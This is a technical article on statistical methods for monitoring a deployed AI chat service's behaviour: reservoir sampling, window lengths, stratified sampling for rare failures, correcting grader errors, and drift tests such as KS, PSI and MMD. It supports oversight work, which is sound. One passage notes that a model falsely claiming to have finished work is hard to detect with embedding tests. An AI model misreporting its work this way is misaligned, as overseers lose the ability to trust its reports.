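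At this rate, filling all 2,000 slots would take about 83 days on average. While some slots are empty, an entering turn replaces an old one with a probability equal to the fraction already full, and otherwise takes an empty slot. Aggarwal solves the slow filling by starting with a high entry probability and lowering it in steps, discarding some turns at random at each step so that the rest keep the right proportions.

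This method measures age in turns, not hours. If traffic doubles, the seven-day half-life becomes three and a half days, and a sudden surge can push out much of the older material. Hentschel, Haas and Tian (2019), in *Temporally-Biased Sampling Schemes for Online Model Management*, tie the decay to the clock instead. For two turns *x* and *y* of ages *a* and *b*, their method R-TBS ensures that

Pr(*x* in sample)/Pr(*y* in sample) = *e*^(−λ*a*)/*e*^(−λ*b*),

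however much the traffic varies, and the sample never exceeds a set size. In one of their examples, λ is 0.058 per batch of data, which makes an item from 40 batches ago a tenth as likely to appear as a new one. The half-life is 0.693/0.058, or about 12 batches. With one batch a day, a half-life of seven days needs a λ of 0.099.

R-TBS tracks the sample size as a number that need not be whole. A size of 1,800.4 means 1,800 turns plus one more with probability 0.4. The sample can also fall well below its maximum size. Suppose a rarely used model version serves 100 turns a day and the half-life is seven days. Even if the program keeps every new turn, the decay rule lets it keep only half of those from seven days ago and a quarter of those from 14 days ago. The sample therefore levels off at about 1,060 turns, even if more slots are available.

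Hentschel and colleagues designed the method for retraining models, where old data helps when earlier patterns return. They cite a Twitter analysis in which a sliding window missed almost a quarter of the top influencers because those users had temporarily stopped posting. In monitoring, old turns dilute a recent change, so a fading sample, like a reservoir that never restarts, works better as the reference than as the sample of current traffic.

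### Choosing the window length

If the flagged rate jumps from 1% to 1.5%, a seven-day window at first still consists mostly of older turns. After *d* days, with *d* at most 7, its expected rate is

(*d* × 1.5% + (7 − *d*) × 1%)/7.

The table compares this with a reservoir that has a seven-day half-life.

| Days since the change | Seven-day window | Reservoir with seven-day half-life |
| --- | --- | --- |
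| 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 1.07% | 1.05% |
| 2 | 1.14% | 1.09% |
| 3 | 1.21% | 1.13% |
| 5 | 1.36% | 1.20% |
| 7 | 1.50% | 1.25% |
| 14 | 1.50% | 1.38% |
| 28 | 1.50% | 1.47% |

A one-day window would show the full 1.5% after a day, but its rate also varies more by chance. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) describes the usual compromise of using a short window for fast changes and a long one for slow changes. The figures below are for the invented service, with 2,000 graded turns a day and a known normal rate of 1%.

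| Window | Standard error at 1% | Days until a jump to 1.5% moves the expected rate by two standard errors | Size of a lasting rise to 1.1%, in standard errors, once the window is full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 0.22 points | 1 | 0.4 |
| 7 days | 0.084 points | 3 | 1.2 |
| 28 days | 0.042 points | 5 | 2.4 |

The one-day window shows the large jump fastest but is nearly useless for detecting the small rise. An operator can calculate all three rates from the same grades, but doing so creates more chances for a false alarm. *The Window Dilemma* mentions a detector by Lazarescu and colleagues that keeps several reference windows of different sizes. *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023) explains that another detector, ADWIN, lengthens its window while the data are stable and shortens it when they change.

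Weekly patterns further restrict the choice of window length. Suppose long tasks make up 12% of turns on weekdays and 5% at weekends. With the earlier rates of 5.5% for long tasks and 0.5% for everything else, the flagged rate is 1.1% on weekdays, 0.75% at weekends and 1% over the whole week. A five-day window then shows 1.1% when it covers Monday to Friday and 0.96% when it includes a whole weekend, so its rate rises and falls every week even though the model's behaviour has not changed. A ten-day window varies less, between 0.96% and 1.03%.

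A window of 7, 14 or 28 days always contains weekdays and weekend days in the same proportion, so the weekly pattern cancels out. A calendar month works less well because 30 days can include eight, nine or ten weekend days. An operator who needs a one-day window can compare each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks. Public holidays still distort the results, and if a Monday holiday has weekend traffic, the seven-day rate falls to 0.95% until that Monday leaves the window.

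### Overlapping windows

When a seven-day window advances by one day, it keeps 12,000 of its 14,000 graded turns. If the turns are independent, the correlation between the rates measured in the two windows is 6/7, or about 0.86. The correlation falls to 5/7 for windows two days apart and to zero for windows seven days apart, which share no turns. With hourly updates, consecutive windows would have a correlation above 0.99.

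High readings on several days in a row are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose the operator sets a threshold that a seven-day window exceeds by chance 5% of the time. If today's window exceeds it and nothing has changed, tomorrow's has about a 57% chance of exceeding it too, compared with 5% if the samples were independent. A rule that waits for two high readings in a row would produce a false alarm on a given pair of consecutive days about 2.8% of the time, compared with 0.25% (5% × 5%) for independent samples.

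Overlap also makes a chart of the rate easy to misread. Each day, the window's rate changes by one-seventh of the difference between the newest day's rate and the rate of the day that drops out. A single bad day at 2.4% raises the window's rate by 0.2 points for a week. The rate then falls when that day leaves the window, which does not mean the system has improved.

To confirm a high reading, the operator can grade turns that did not contribute to it. The next day's 2,000 turns are an independent but noisy check, and an independent seven-day window takes another week. If the log still holds the messages, the operator can also draw a second sample of 14,000 from the same seven days. That would show whether chance in the first draw caused the high reading, but not whether those seven days were unusual.

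## Sampling for rare behaviours and correcting the grader

A longer window helps an operator detect a small rise in a 1% behaviour, but much rarer behaviours need a different kind of sample. Suppose the invented service's model gives dangerous medical advice in 3 of every 100,000 turns, or 30 times a day across the whole log. A uniform daily sample of 2,000 turns would contain 0.06 cases on average, or about one every 17 days. If the rate doubled, a case would appear about every eight days, and the operator would need months of grading to notice the difference.

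### What zero cases can rule out

On 94% of days, the sample contains no cases. Such a sample can only put an upper limit on the true rate. By the rule of three, if *n* graded turns contain no cases, the true rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The rule holds because the chance of *n* clean turns in a row at a true rate *p* is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, since ln 0.05 is close to −3.

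A day of 2,000 graded turns with no cases therefore rules out only rates above 0.15%, 50 times the actual rate. To rule out rates above 3 in 100,000, the operator needs 100,000 graded turns with no cases, which takes 50 days.

A small sample can measure the overall rate well and still miss many of the inputs that cause failures. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave 5,694 risky test prompts to the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B, five times each. Of these prompts, 4,923 produced no unsafe response, but 790 of those produced at least one in a separate run with 150 responses per prompt. The overall share of unsafe responses was nearly the same in both runs, at 7.50% in the first and 7.54% in the second.

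Some of the 790 may be grader errors. The automated grader that labelled the responses agreed with a human on 80% of a 200-response check. If a grader wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000, it would flag 14% of prompts that never produce an unsafe response at least once in 150 tries.

### Grading suspicious turns more often

The operator can find more cases by running a lightweight classifier over the whole log, then grading a larger share of the turns it selects than of the rest. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends a broad automatic scan followed by manual review for rare behaviours. Broadwater and Broadwater tested a similar idea by training a model on the results of the first five responses and using it to rank the apparently safe prompts by risk. The top tenth contained 25.4% of the failures that later appeared in Qwen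 and 18.7% of those in Gemma 3n E4B, compared with the 10% expected in a random tenth.

A sample chosen this way overrepresents suspicious turns, so the operator has to weight the results. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator does this by counting each case as 1/π cases, where π is the turn's inclusion probability:

estimated cases in the log = Σ 1/π, summed over the graded turns that show the behaviour.

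A turn with a 1-in-500 chance of selection stands for 500 turns. The same formula corrects the weighted reservoir described earlier, whose raw flagged rate was 2.3%. Its 713 turns from long tasks include about 39 flagged turns, each standing for 140, and its 1,287 other turns include about 6.4, each standing for 699. Together they stand for 10,000 flagged turns in a million, the correct rate of 1%.

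Suppose the classifier selects 5,000 of the day's million turns and catches 24 of the 30 cases of dangerous advice. The operator grades 1,000 turns from each group.

| Group | Turns | Cases | Graded | Cases found per day, on average | Each found case stands for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selected by the classifier | 5,000 | 24 | 1,000 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Not selected | 995,000 | 6 | 1,000 | 0.006 | 995 |

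The operator now finds about 4.8 cases a day, 80 times as many as with a uniform sample. The estimate of the total is correct on average, since 4.8 × 5 + 0.006 × 995 = 30, but on any single day it is usually too low. On about 165 days out of 166, the unselected sample contains no case and the estimate averages 24. On the remaining day, one case adds 995 and the estimate rises to about 1,019, 34 times the true number.

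If the operator mainly wants to know whether the behaviour has become more common, the selected group may be enough. Grading 2,000 selected turns a day would find about 9.6 cases, and about 19 if the behaviour became twice as common. This works only while the classifier catches the same share of cases. If a new model version gives bad advice in a form the classifier misses, the count stays flat or falls. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise also reviewing turns that the scanner did not flag.

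### Dividing the grading between groups

Neyman allocation divides a fixed number of grades so that the estimate of the total has the smallest possible standard error. Each group receives a share proportional to

*N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *N* is the number of turns in the group and *p* is its rate of cases. The square root measures how much turns within the group differ, so large and varied groups get more grading. Here the formula gives about 346 for the selected turns and 2,443 for the others. The best split is therefore about 250 selected turns and 1,750 unselected ones.

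| Design | Selected turns graded | Unselected turns graded | Cases found per day | Standard error of the estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform sample | about 10 | about 1,990 | 0.06 | 122 |
| Equal split | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.8 | 78 |
| Neyman allocation | 250 | 1,750 | 1.2 | 62 |

Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate but finds only a quarter as many cases as the equal split. An operator who wants examples to investigate should grade more of the selected turns. None of the three designs gives a useful estimate of the total from one day, because even the smallest standard error is twice the true number of cases.

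The formula also requires rates that the operator does not know in advance. If the unselected turns have produced no cases so far and the operator enters a rate of zero, the formula assigns them no grading. The six missed cases a day would never appear in the sample, so it is safer to set a minimum sample size for each group.

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in real evaluation data. They used datasets in which people had already judged every item, so they could compare each estimate with the result from all the judgments. Grading more items where the automatic scores seemed uncertain reduced the error on some datasets but increased it on others, because people's judgments in those datasets varied a lot even where the scores seemed certain.

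They recommend starting with a simpler design that sorts items into groups by automatic score, grades each group in proportion to its size, and weights the results by group size. With ten groups, adding a statistical correction based on the scores reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1.00–5.27% in their main tests. But they studied common outcomes, such as which of two responses people prefer. For the dangerous advice, a proportional split assigns 10 of the 2,000 grades to the selected group and has almost the same standard error as a uniform sample.

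### Why a pooled rate is misleading

With an equal split, dividing the cases found by the turns graded gives 4.8/2,000, or 0.24%, which is 80 times the true rate. This pooled rate is too high because the classifier flags half of the graded turns as suspicious, but only 0.5% of real traffic. The rate also changes with the split. Grading 1,500 flagged turns and 500 others would raise it to 0.36%, even if the model's behaviour stayed the same.

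Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept their samples separate for this reason in *RealCompanion*, which studied how often people's messages to an AI companion depend on something said outside the current thread. In a random sample of 1,169 messages, 40 did (3.4%). To get more examples, they added a second sample rich in such messages. Pooling the two samples would give a rate of 10.9% (167 of 1,533). They used only the random sample to estimate how common these messages are, and the enriched sample to study how AI systems respond to them.

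### Near-duplicates in templated traffic

Uniform sampling can also waste grading on nearly identical requests. In a company, much of the traffic comes from software that inserts a name, number or document into a fixed prompt. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in building a test set from about 100,000 monthly queries on a corporate platform that serves more than 200 internal applications. It compares several ways to sample requests that are varied but still resemble the real traffic.

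The greedy max-min method starts with a random request and repeatedly adds the one least similar to any already chosen. The #InsTag method favours requests on varied topics. The paper's template-based method masks the parts that vary, such as numbers and identifiers, and groups requests whose remaining text is nearly the same. It gives each group places in the sample in proportion to the square root of its size, and fills them with the requests whose variable parts differ most.

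The measure of diversity was the average difference in wording between pairs of sampled requests, so a higher value means a more varied sample. The measure of closeness to production was the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the sample and the production traffic have the same mix. This distance was calculated separately for the model requested, the prompt length, the application and the type of task.

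| Measure | Template-based | Greedy max-min | Uniform random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diversity | 0.953 | 0.944 | 0.653 |
| Distance: task type | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.000 |
| Distance: application | 0.281 | 0.683 | 0.001 |
| Distance: prompt length | 0.098 | 0.295 | 0.083 |
| Distance: model requested | 0.122 | 0.403 | 0.001 |

The template-based sample was slightly more varied than the greedy one and much closer to production traffic. #InsTag distorted the mix of task types most, with a distance of 0.145, and its distance for the requested model was 0.342. The uniform sample matched production traffic best on every measure but was the least varied.

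Matching production matters more when the sample is used to estimate the rate of flagged turns. Suppose one template accounts for 10,000 turns and another for 100. Under the square-root rule, the larger template gets only ten times as many places in the sample, so each turn from the smaller one is ten times as likely to be included. Horvitz–Thompson weights would correct for this if the operator picked turns at random within each template. But Tsymboi and colleagues' method picks the most dissimilar turns, so their chances of being included are unknown. The method is therefore better suited to building a test set or searching for new kinds of failure than to measuring a rate. Near-duplicates in a uniform sample don't bias the estimated rate, although they can make the graded turns less independent.

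### What grader errors do to the rate

The calculations so far assume that the grader is always right. A real grader misses some cases and flags some harmless turns. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless turns that it passes. The false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. Together they determine the flagged rate:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

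If a grader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, a true rate of 1% gives an observed rate of 0.9% + 0.99% = 1.89%, so more than half of the flags are wrong. A true rate of 1.5% gives an observed rate of 2.335%. The true rate rose by 0.5 percentage points, but the observed rate rose by only 0.445, which is 0.5 multiplied by 0.89. The factor 0.89 is sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's *J*. As long as the grader's error rates stay constant and *J* is above zero, the errors shrink every change by the same factor but never reverse it or reduce it to zero.

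The grader's errors make the change harder to detect. With 2,000 graded turns, the rise would be about 2.2 standard errors with a perfect grader, but it is about 1.5 with this one. The operator would need about 4,700 graded turns to make up the difference. The same grader would be of little use alone for finding the dangerous advice, because it would flag about 10,000 of the day's million turns and only 27 of those flags would be correct.

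Switching to a new grader can still make the behaviour look more common than before, as the stricter grader did in the earlier example. With the same sensitivity but a false-positive rate of 1.45% instead of 1%, the new grader would flag 2.34% of turns at an unchanged true rate of 1%, the same share the old grader would flag if the true rate rose to 1.5%. The anchor set described earlier is one way to detect this. Dubois and colleagues advise operators to revalidate the whole grading setup whenever they change the grader's model.

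An unchanged grader may also misjudge one model's responses more often than another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Mistral Large to grade two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. The grader's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. An operator who uses the same grader to compare model versions runs the same risk.

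### Correcting the rate with human labels

If the operator knows the grader's error rates, they can solve the formula above for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate)/(sensitivity − false-positive rate).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for language-model graders. In the example, it gives (1.89% − 1%)/0.89 = 1%.

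In practice, the operator has to estimate the error rates from turns that people have also labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + θ² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁]/(*s* − *f*)²,

where *p* is the observed rate, θ the true rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. The grader has graded *n* turns, and people have labelled *m*₀ harmless turns and *m*₁ real cases.

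With 2,000 graded turns, 500 labelled harmless turns and 50 labelled cases, the corrected rate of 1% has a standard error of 0.60 percentage points. Two-thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate, so for a rare behaviour most human labels should go to harmless turns. Labelling 5,000 harmless turns instead of 500 reduces the standard error to 0.38 points. Lee and colleagues propose a small pilot round to decide how to divide the labels between harmless turns and cases.

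Even in published work, calibration sets can be small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. The grader wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so its true false-positive rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 9%. That estimate may be precise enough for measuring a common outcome, but it would be useless for a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time.

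Measuring a change in the rate is easier than measuring the rate itself. If the grader's error rates are the same in both periods, the false-positive rate cancels out, and the true change is the observed change divided by *J*. In the example, dividing the observed rise of 0.445 points by 0.89 gives the true rise of 0.5 points.

Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels differently. It starts from the rate that people found in a random subsample, then adjusts it by comparing the grader's flags in that subsample with its flags in the full sample. Fiedler writes a refined version, PPI++, as

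estimated rate = human rate in subsample + λ × (grader's rate in full sample − grader's rate in subsample),

where λ sets how much to trust the grader.

Suppose the grader has checked 60,000 turns in 30 days, and people have labelled a random 3,000 of them and found the behaviour in 1.10%. The grader flagged 2.10% of this subsample but only 1.89% of all 60,000 turns, so the subsample probably contains too many cases by chance. The best λ is about 0.48, which gives 1.10% + 0.48 × (1.89% − 2.10%) = 1.00%. The standard error is about 0.14 percentage points, compared with 0.18 for the human labels alone. The original method fixes λ at 1, and with this many false positives it would do slightly worse than ignoring the grader. As the grader gets worse, the best λ approaches zero, and the PPI++ estimate approaches the one from human labels alone.

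The choice between these methods depends on whether the grader's errors stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the traffic changes if the grader's errors depend only on whether a turn is truly a case, so the operator could keep using old human labels. They also show that prediction-powered methods can become biased when the labelled turns come from a different mix of traffic.

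In Fiedler's biology test, the grader's errors did depend on the model. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the same calibration labels for both models, made the wrong result worse and put Gemma 33 points behind. PPI++, using separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Operators therefore have good reason to collect some fresh human labels for every new model version.

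*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, using the human labels to limit each error rate to a plausible range. This adds a little bias but reduces random variation. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that did not divide the data into groups. A version that grouped responses by the grader's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The largest gains came when there were few human labels.

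No formula can correct a grader that never flags anything, because its observed rate is zero whether there are no defects or hundreds. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, checked the automatic gate on a deployed food-ordering agent by reading the agent's test conversations. The gate had caught two of nine recurring problems in one batch and none of 23 defects in another. By the rule of three, the second result is consistent with a sensitivity of up to 13%. The misses were partly due to a software problem. In a set of 220 conversations, notes from the language model behind the grading mentioned a suspected bug in 125, but the gate did not use those notes.

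Human labels have a similar limit when the behaviour is very rare. A random sample of 3,000 turns contains 0.09 cases of dangerous advice on average, so the operator would usually have no real cases for measuring the grader's sensitivity. People can instead check a random 1,000 of the 10,000 turns that the grader flags each day. They would find about 2.7 cases, each representing ten among the flagged turns. This check would not find the three cases a day that the grader misses, which are spread among the 990,000 unflagged turns.

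## Comparing an old sample with a new one

Suppose the invented service's flagged rate has risen from 1% to 1.5%, and the operator has one sample from before the rise and one from after it. The two-proportion test divides the difference between the two measured rates by its standard error:

*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁)/√(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of graded turns, and *p* is the rate in both samples combined. If nothing has changed, *z* falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. A value outside that range is significant at the 5% level.

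If 20 of 2,000 turns are flagged on one day and 30 of 2,000 on another, *z* is about 1.4. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed, is about 15%. If 140 of 14,000 turns are flagged in one week and 210 of 14,000 in another, *z* is about 3.8 and the p-value is about 0.0002. The test would detect this rise from 1% to 1.5% about 30% of the time with daily samples and 96% of the time with weekly ones. These figures assume that turns are independent. If turns from the same user resemble each other, the evidence is weaker than *z* suggests.

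A larger reference sample helps up to a point. Comparing one day with the previous 28 days gives a *z* of about 2.2. Adding more old turns would barely raise it, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the new day's 2,000 turns.

A flag records only a yes or no for each turn. Other tests can use the extra detail if the grader gives a score or a category, or if the operator wants to compare the text itself.

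### Numeric scores

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test takes a number for each turn, such as a grader's score from 0 to 100 or the length of the response. For each possible value *v*, it compares the share of old turns at or below *v* with the share of new turns at or below *v*. The statistic is the largest gap:

*D* = max |*F*old(*v*) − *F*new(*v*)|, over all values *v*.

If 80% of old responses scored 30 or less but only 74% of new ones did, and the gap is no larger at any other score, *D* is 0.06. The threshold for significance at the 5% level is about 1.36 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂), or 0.043 with 2,000 responses in each sample, so this difference is significant. The test can also detect a change in the spread of the scores when their average stays the same.

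The KS test is weak when only a few turns change. If 0.5% of turns move from low scores to high ones, *D* can rise by at most 0.005. The threshold for two weekly samples is 0.016, so the test would usually miss a change that the two-proportion test detects easily. The operator would need about 150,000 graded turns in each sample to lower the threshold to 0.005.

The values also need a natural order. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of how bank customers apply for credit: at a branch, online, by phone or after a marketing call. These channels have no natural order, so the largest gap depends on the order in which the analyst lists them.

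### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) works with categories in any order, or with numeric scores divided into bins. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, describes monitoring tools as having converged on KS tests for continuous measures and PSI for discrete ones. If *q* is a bin's share of the old sample and *p* its share of the new one, then

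PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*), summed over all bins.

Users commonly treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as a reason to investigate, and anything higher as a major change. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023), Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues trace these thresholds to Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring and call them arbitrary because they ignore sample size.

PSI is above zero even when nothing has changed, since two random samples never match exactly. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation*, give its approximate distribution in that case as

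(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) × χ² with *B* − 1 degrees of freedom,

where *B* is the number of bins. The average of a χ² (chi-squared) variable equals its degrees of freedom, so the expected PSI without any change is (*B* − 1)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂). With ten bins and 100 turns on each side, that is 9 × 0.02 = 0.18, well above the warning line. About 83% of such comparisons would exceed 0.1 and about 19% would exceed 0.25, all of them false alarms.

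With 2,000 turns on each side, the expected value falls to 0.009, and any value above 0.017 is significant at the 5% level. The usual thresholds are far too high for samples of this size. In a simulation by Potgieter and colleagues with ten categories and 500 observations, a moderate shift with a true index of 0.1 exceeded the 0.25 threshold in only 0.03% of runs.

Fixed PSI thresholds miss small changes in a rare behaviour, whatever the sample size. A rise in the flagged rate from 1% to 1.5% gives a PSI of 0.002, and the rate would have to reach about 6.3% before PSI reached 0.1. But dividing 0.002 by (1/14,000 + 1/14,000), as the formula requires, gives about 14.4, and the square root of that is 3.8, the same as *z* for the weekly samples. PSI can therefore detect the change if the operator accounts for sample size instead of using a fixed threshold.

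Nie and colleagues used a threshold based on sample size to check whether eBay was dividing traffic evenly in its experiments. In 306 experiments with no fault, their PSI test produced no false alarms, compared with one for KS and 31 for Pearson's chi-squared test, a standard test for counts in categories. Some of this advantage may come from a higher threshold, because they treated the planned even split, which they knew exactly, as if it were another random sample. With samples of equal size, this doubles the threshold.

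PSI also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one sample but not the other, as du Pisanie and colleagues note. This will happen often with rare behaviours. Merging small bins avoids the problem but can hide the change that the operator wants to see.

### Comparing the text itself

An embedding model turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, often several hundred, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two samples of these lists through the average similarity of their pairs:

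MMD² = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) defines the similarity of *x* and *y* as *e*^(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/σ), where ‖*x* − *y*‖ is the distance between them and σ is the median distance in the combined sample. Similarity is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for very different ones. If the average similarity is 0.62 within the old sample, 0.60 within the new one and 0.58 between them, MMD² is 0.62 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.06. If nothing had changed, it would be close to 0.

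Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no bins or grading, but it has to compare every pair of texts. Two samples of 2,000 turns each require about eight million comparisons, and two weekly samples of 14,000 each require about 392 million. The test also loses power as the lists of numbers representing the texts get longer.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old turns from new ones. The operator trains it on half of each sample and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, its expected accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. With 2,000 turns in the test half, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, and an accuracy above about 52.2% is significant. The operator can also read the turns that the classifier most confidently labels as new. The method's main weakness is that the classifier needs enough data to learn a difference before it can detect one.

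Rabanser and colleagues use a binomial test to compare the classifier's accuracy with chance. A permutation test can do the same job, and it also supplies the p-value for MMD, whose normal range depends on the data. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the statistic for the real old and new samples.
2. Pool the turns and randomly relabel them as old or new, keeping the sample sizes the same.
3. Calculate the statistic again, and repeat the shuffling many times, for example 999.
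4. Count the shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1.

If 11 of 999 shuffles match or exceed the real value, the p-value is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. The test is valid if the turns are exchangeable, because every assignment of dates is then equally likely. It doesn't require a formula for the statistic's distribution. When turns from one user resemble each other, however, shuffling single turns separates them, so the operator has to shuffle whole users instead.

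The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), a study of how models handle invented languages, there were several KS comparisons of 50 outputs with 50 others in which no shuffle gave a result as extreme as the real one, so the permutation p-value could only be reported as below 0.00001. The standard formula gave values around 10⁻²⁷ or smaller. The program can reuse the same similarities in every shuffle for MMD, and it can avoid retraining a classifier by shuffling only the labels in the test half.

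### How well the tests detect change

Rabanser and colleagues compared these tests on two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They added noise, rotated images, removed examples of one class and made other changes, affecting 10%, 50% or 100% of the data. The table shows how often each approach detected a change at the 5% significance level.

| Test | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
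| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KS tests on the outputs of an image classifier | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The KS tests did best at most sample sizes, even though they compared each output separately and needed a strict correction for running several tests. They used the outputs of a classifier already trained to recognise what the images showed. For a chat service, the closest equivalent would be to compare the grader's scores instead of the raw text. With 1,000 new images, the KS tests detected 84% of shifts that affected every image but only 54% of those that affected a tenth of them. The behaviour change in the invented service is rarer still, affecting one turn in 200.

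*Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) groups the embeddings of the old texts into clusters and assigns each new text to the nearest one. It then compares the clusters' shares in the two samples using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure related to PSI that stays finite when a cluster is empty. The paper tests six ways of representing text on newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews. Word2Vec, an older method based on single words, was generally poor at revealing drift. Google's Universal Sentence Encoder and two OpenAI embedding models did well, though none was always the best. Sensitivity improved little beyond six to ten clusters and about 256 numbers per embedding.

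*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) proposes a test based on nearest neighbours to reduce the computation that MMD requires. The test pools the two samples and counts how many old texts have another old text as their nearest neighbour. With 2,000 texts on each side and no change, the expected count is 2,000 × 1,999/3,999, or about 1,000. A much higher count means that the old texts cluster apart from the new ones. The count's mean and variance under shuffling have exact formulas, so with large samples the operator can get a p-value without shuffling.

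In speed tests with up to 32,768 points, this method's running time grew much more slowly than that of MMD, which ran out of graphics memory sooner. Zakharov and colleagues also report that its power is competitive with that of MMD and other tests on artificial data, on telling human-written from machine-written text, and on detecting hallucinations. These tasks differ from monitoring a service, where the old and new responses both come from language models and may be nearly identical in style.

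### New topics and new tendencies

Embedding tests detect a new topic more easily than a change in how the model behaves. If users start asking about tax returns, many of the new messages will have embeddings in a different region of the space. If the model starts claiming to have finished work it has not done, the change is harder to detect, because a false "the report is ready" has almost the same embedding as a true one.

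The number of turns that change matters too. Earlier, a doubling of long tasks from 10% to 20% of traffic and worse handling of those tasks each raised the flagged rate from 1% to 1.5%. The best accuracy that any classifier can reach in telling old turns from new is

50% + half the total variation distance,

where the total variation distance is the smallest share of turns that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. For the traffic drift, this distance is 10%, so the best accuracy is 55%, about 4.5 standard errors above chance with 2,000 test turns. For the behaviour change, it is 0.5%, and the best accuracy is 50.25%. Even with 100,000 test turns, that is only about 1.6 standard errors above chance, and it assumes that the classifier recognises every bad response perfectly.

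Gupta and colleagues created drift in two of their datasets by changing the mix of newsgroup topics or of the demographic groups mentioned in comments, and in the third they compared reviews from different years. None of these changes involved how a model responds. *MMD-Flagger* (2025) uses MMD to look for hallucinated answers. On a set of trivia questions, versions based on word embeddings or averaged internal states scored about 0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That task concerns single answers, not two periods of traffic, but the result suggests that such a test may do little to separate false answers from true ones.

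Embedding tests can still detect a behaviour change that affects most responses, such as a new version that writes much longer answers or refuses many more requests. To detect traffic drift, the operator should embed only the users' messages, preferably the first in each conversation, because later messages depend on the model's responses.

Categories can also reveal traffic drift, and are easier to interpret. The Microsoft system in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* describes each interaction by 21 attributes, such as the user's intent, the subject and the expected length of the output. It measures how far live traffic differs from a test set on each attribute, then divides that distance by the average distance after randomly reshuffling the category shares. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means a match no better than chance.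 The score measures the size of the difference, but it doesn't provide a p-value because the program shuffles the shares and not the turns.

### Testing many behaviours at once

An operator who checks 20 behaviours in five model versions every day runs 100 daily tests. At the 5% level, about five of them will produce false alarms on average when nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of a day without any false alarm is 0.6%.

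The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 tests, a result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.0005, which means a *z* beyond about 3.5. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the batch at 5% or less, however the tests are related, which is why Rabanser and colleagues chose it. The correction also lowers power. For two weekly samples of 14,000, the chance of detecting the rise to 1.5% falls from 96% to 61%. If the five versions share the grading equally, each has only 2,800 turns a week, and the chance of detecting the same rise in one version falls from about 39% to 4%.

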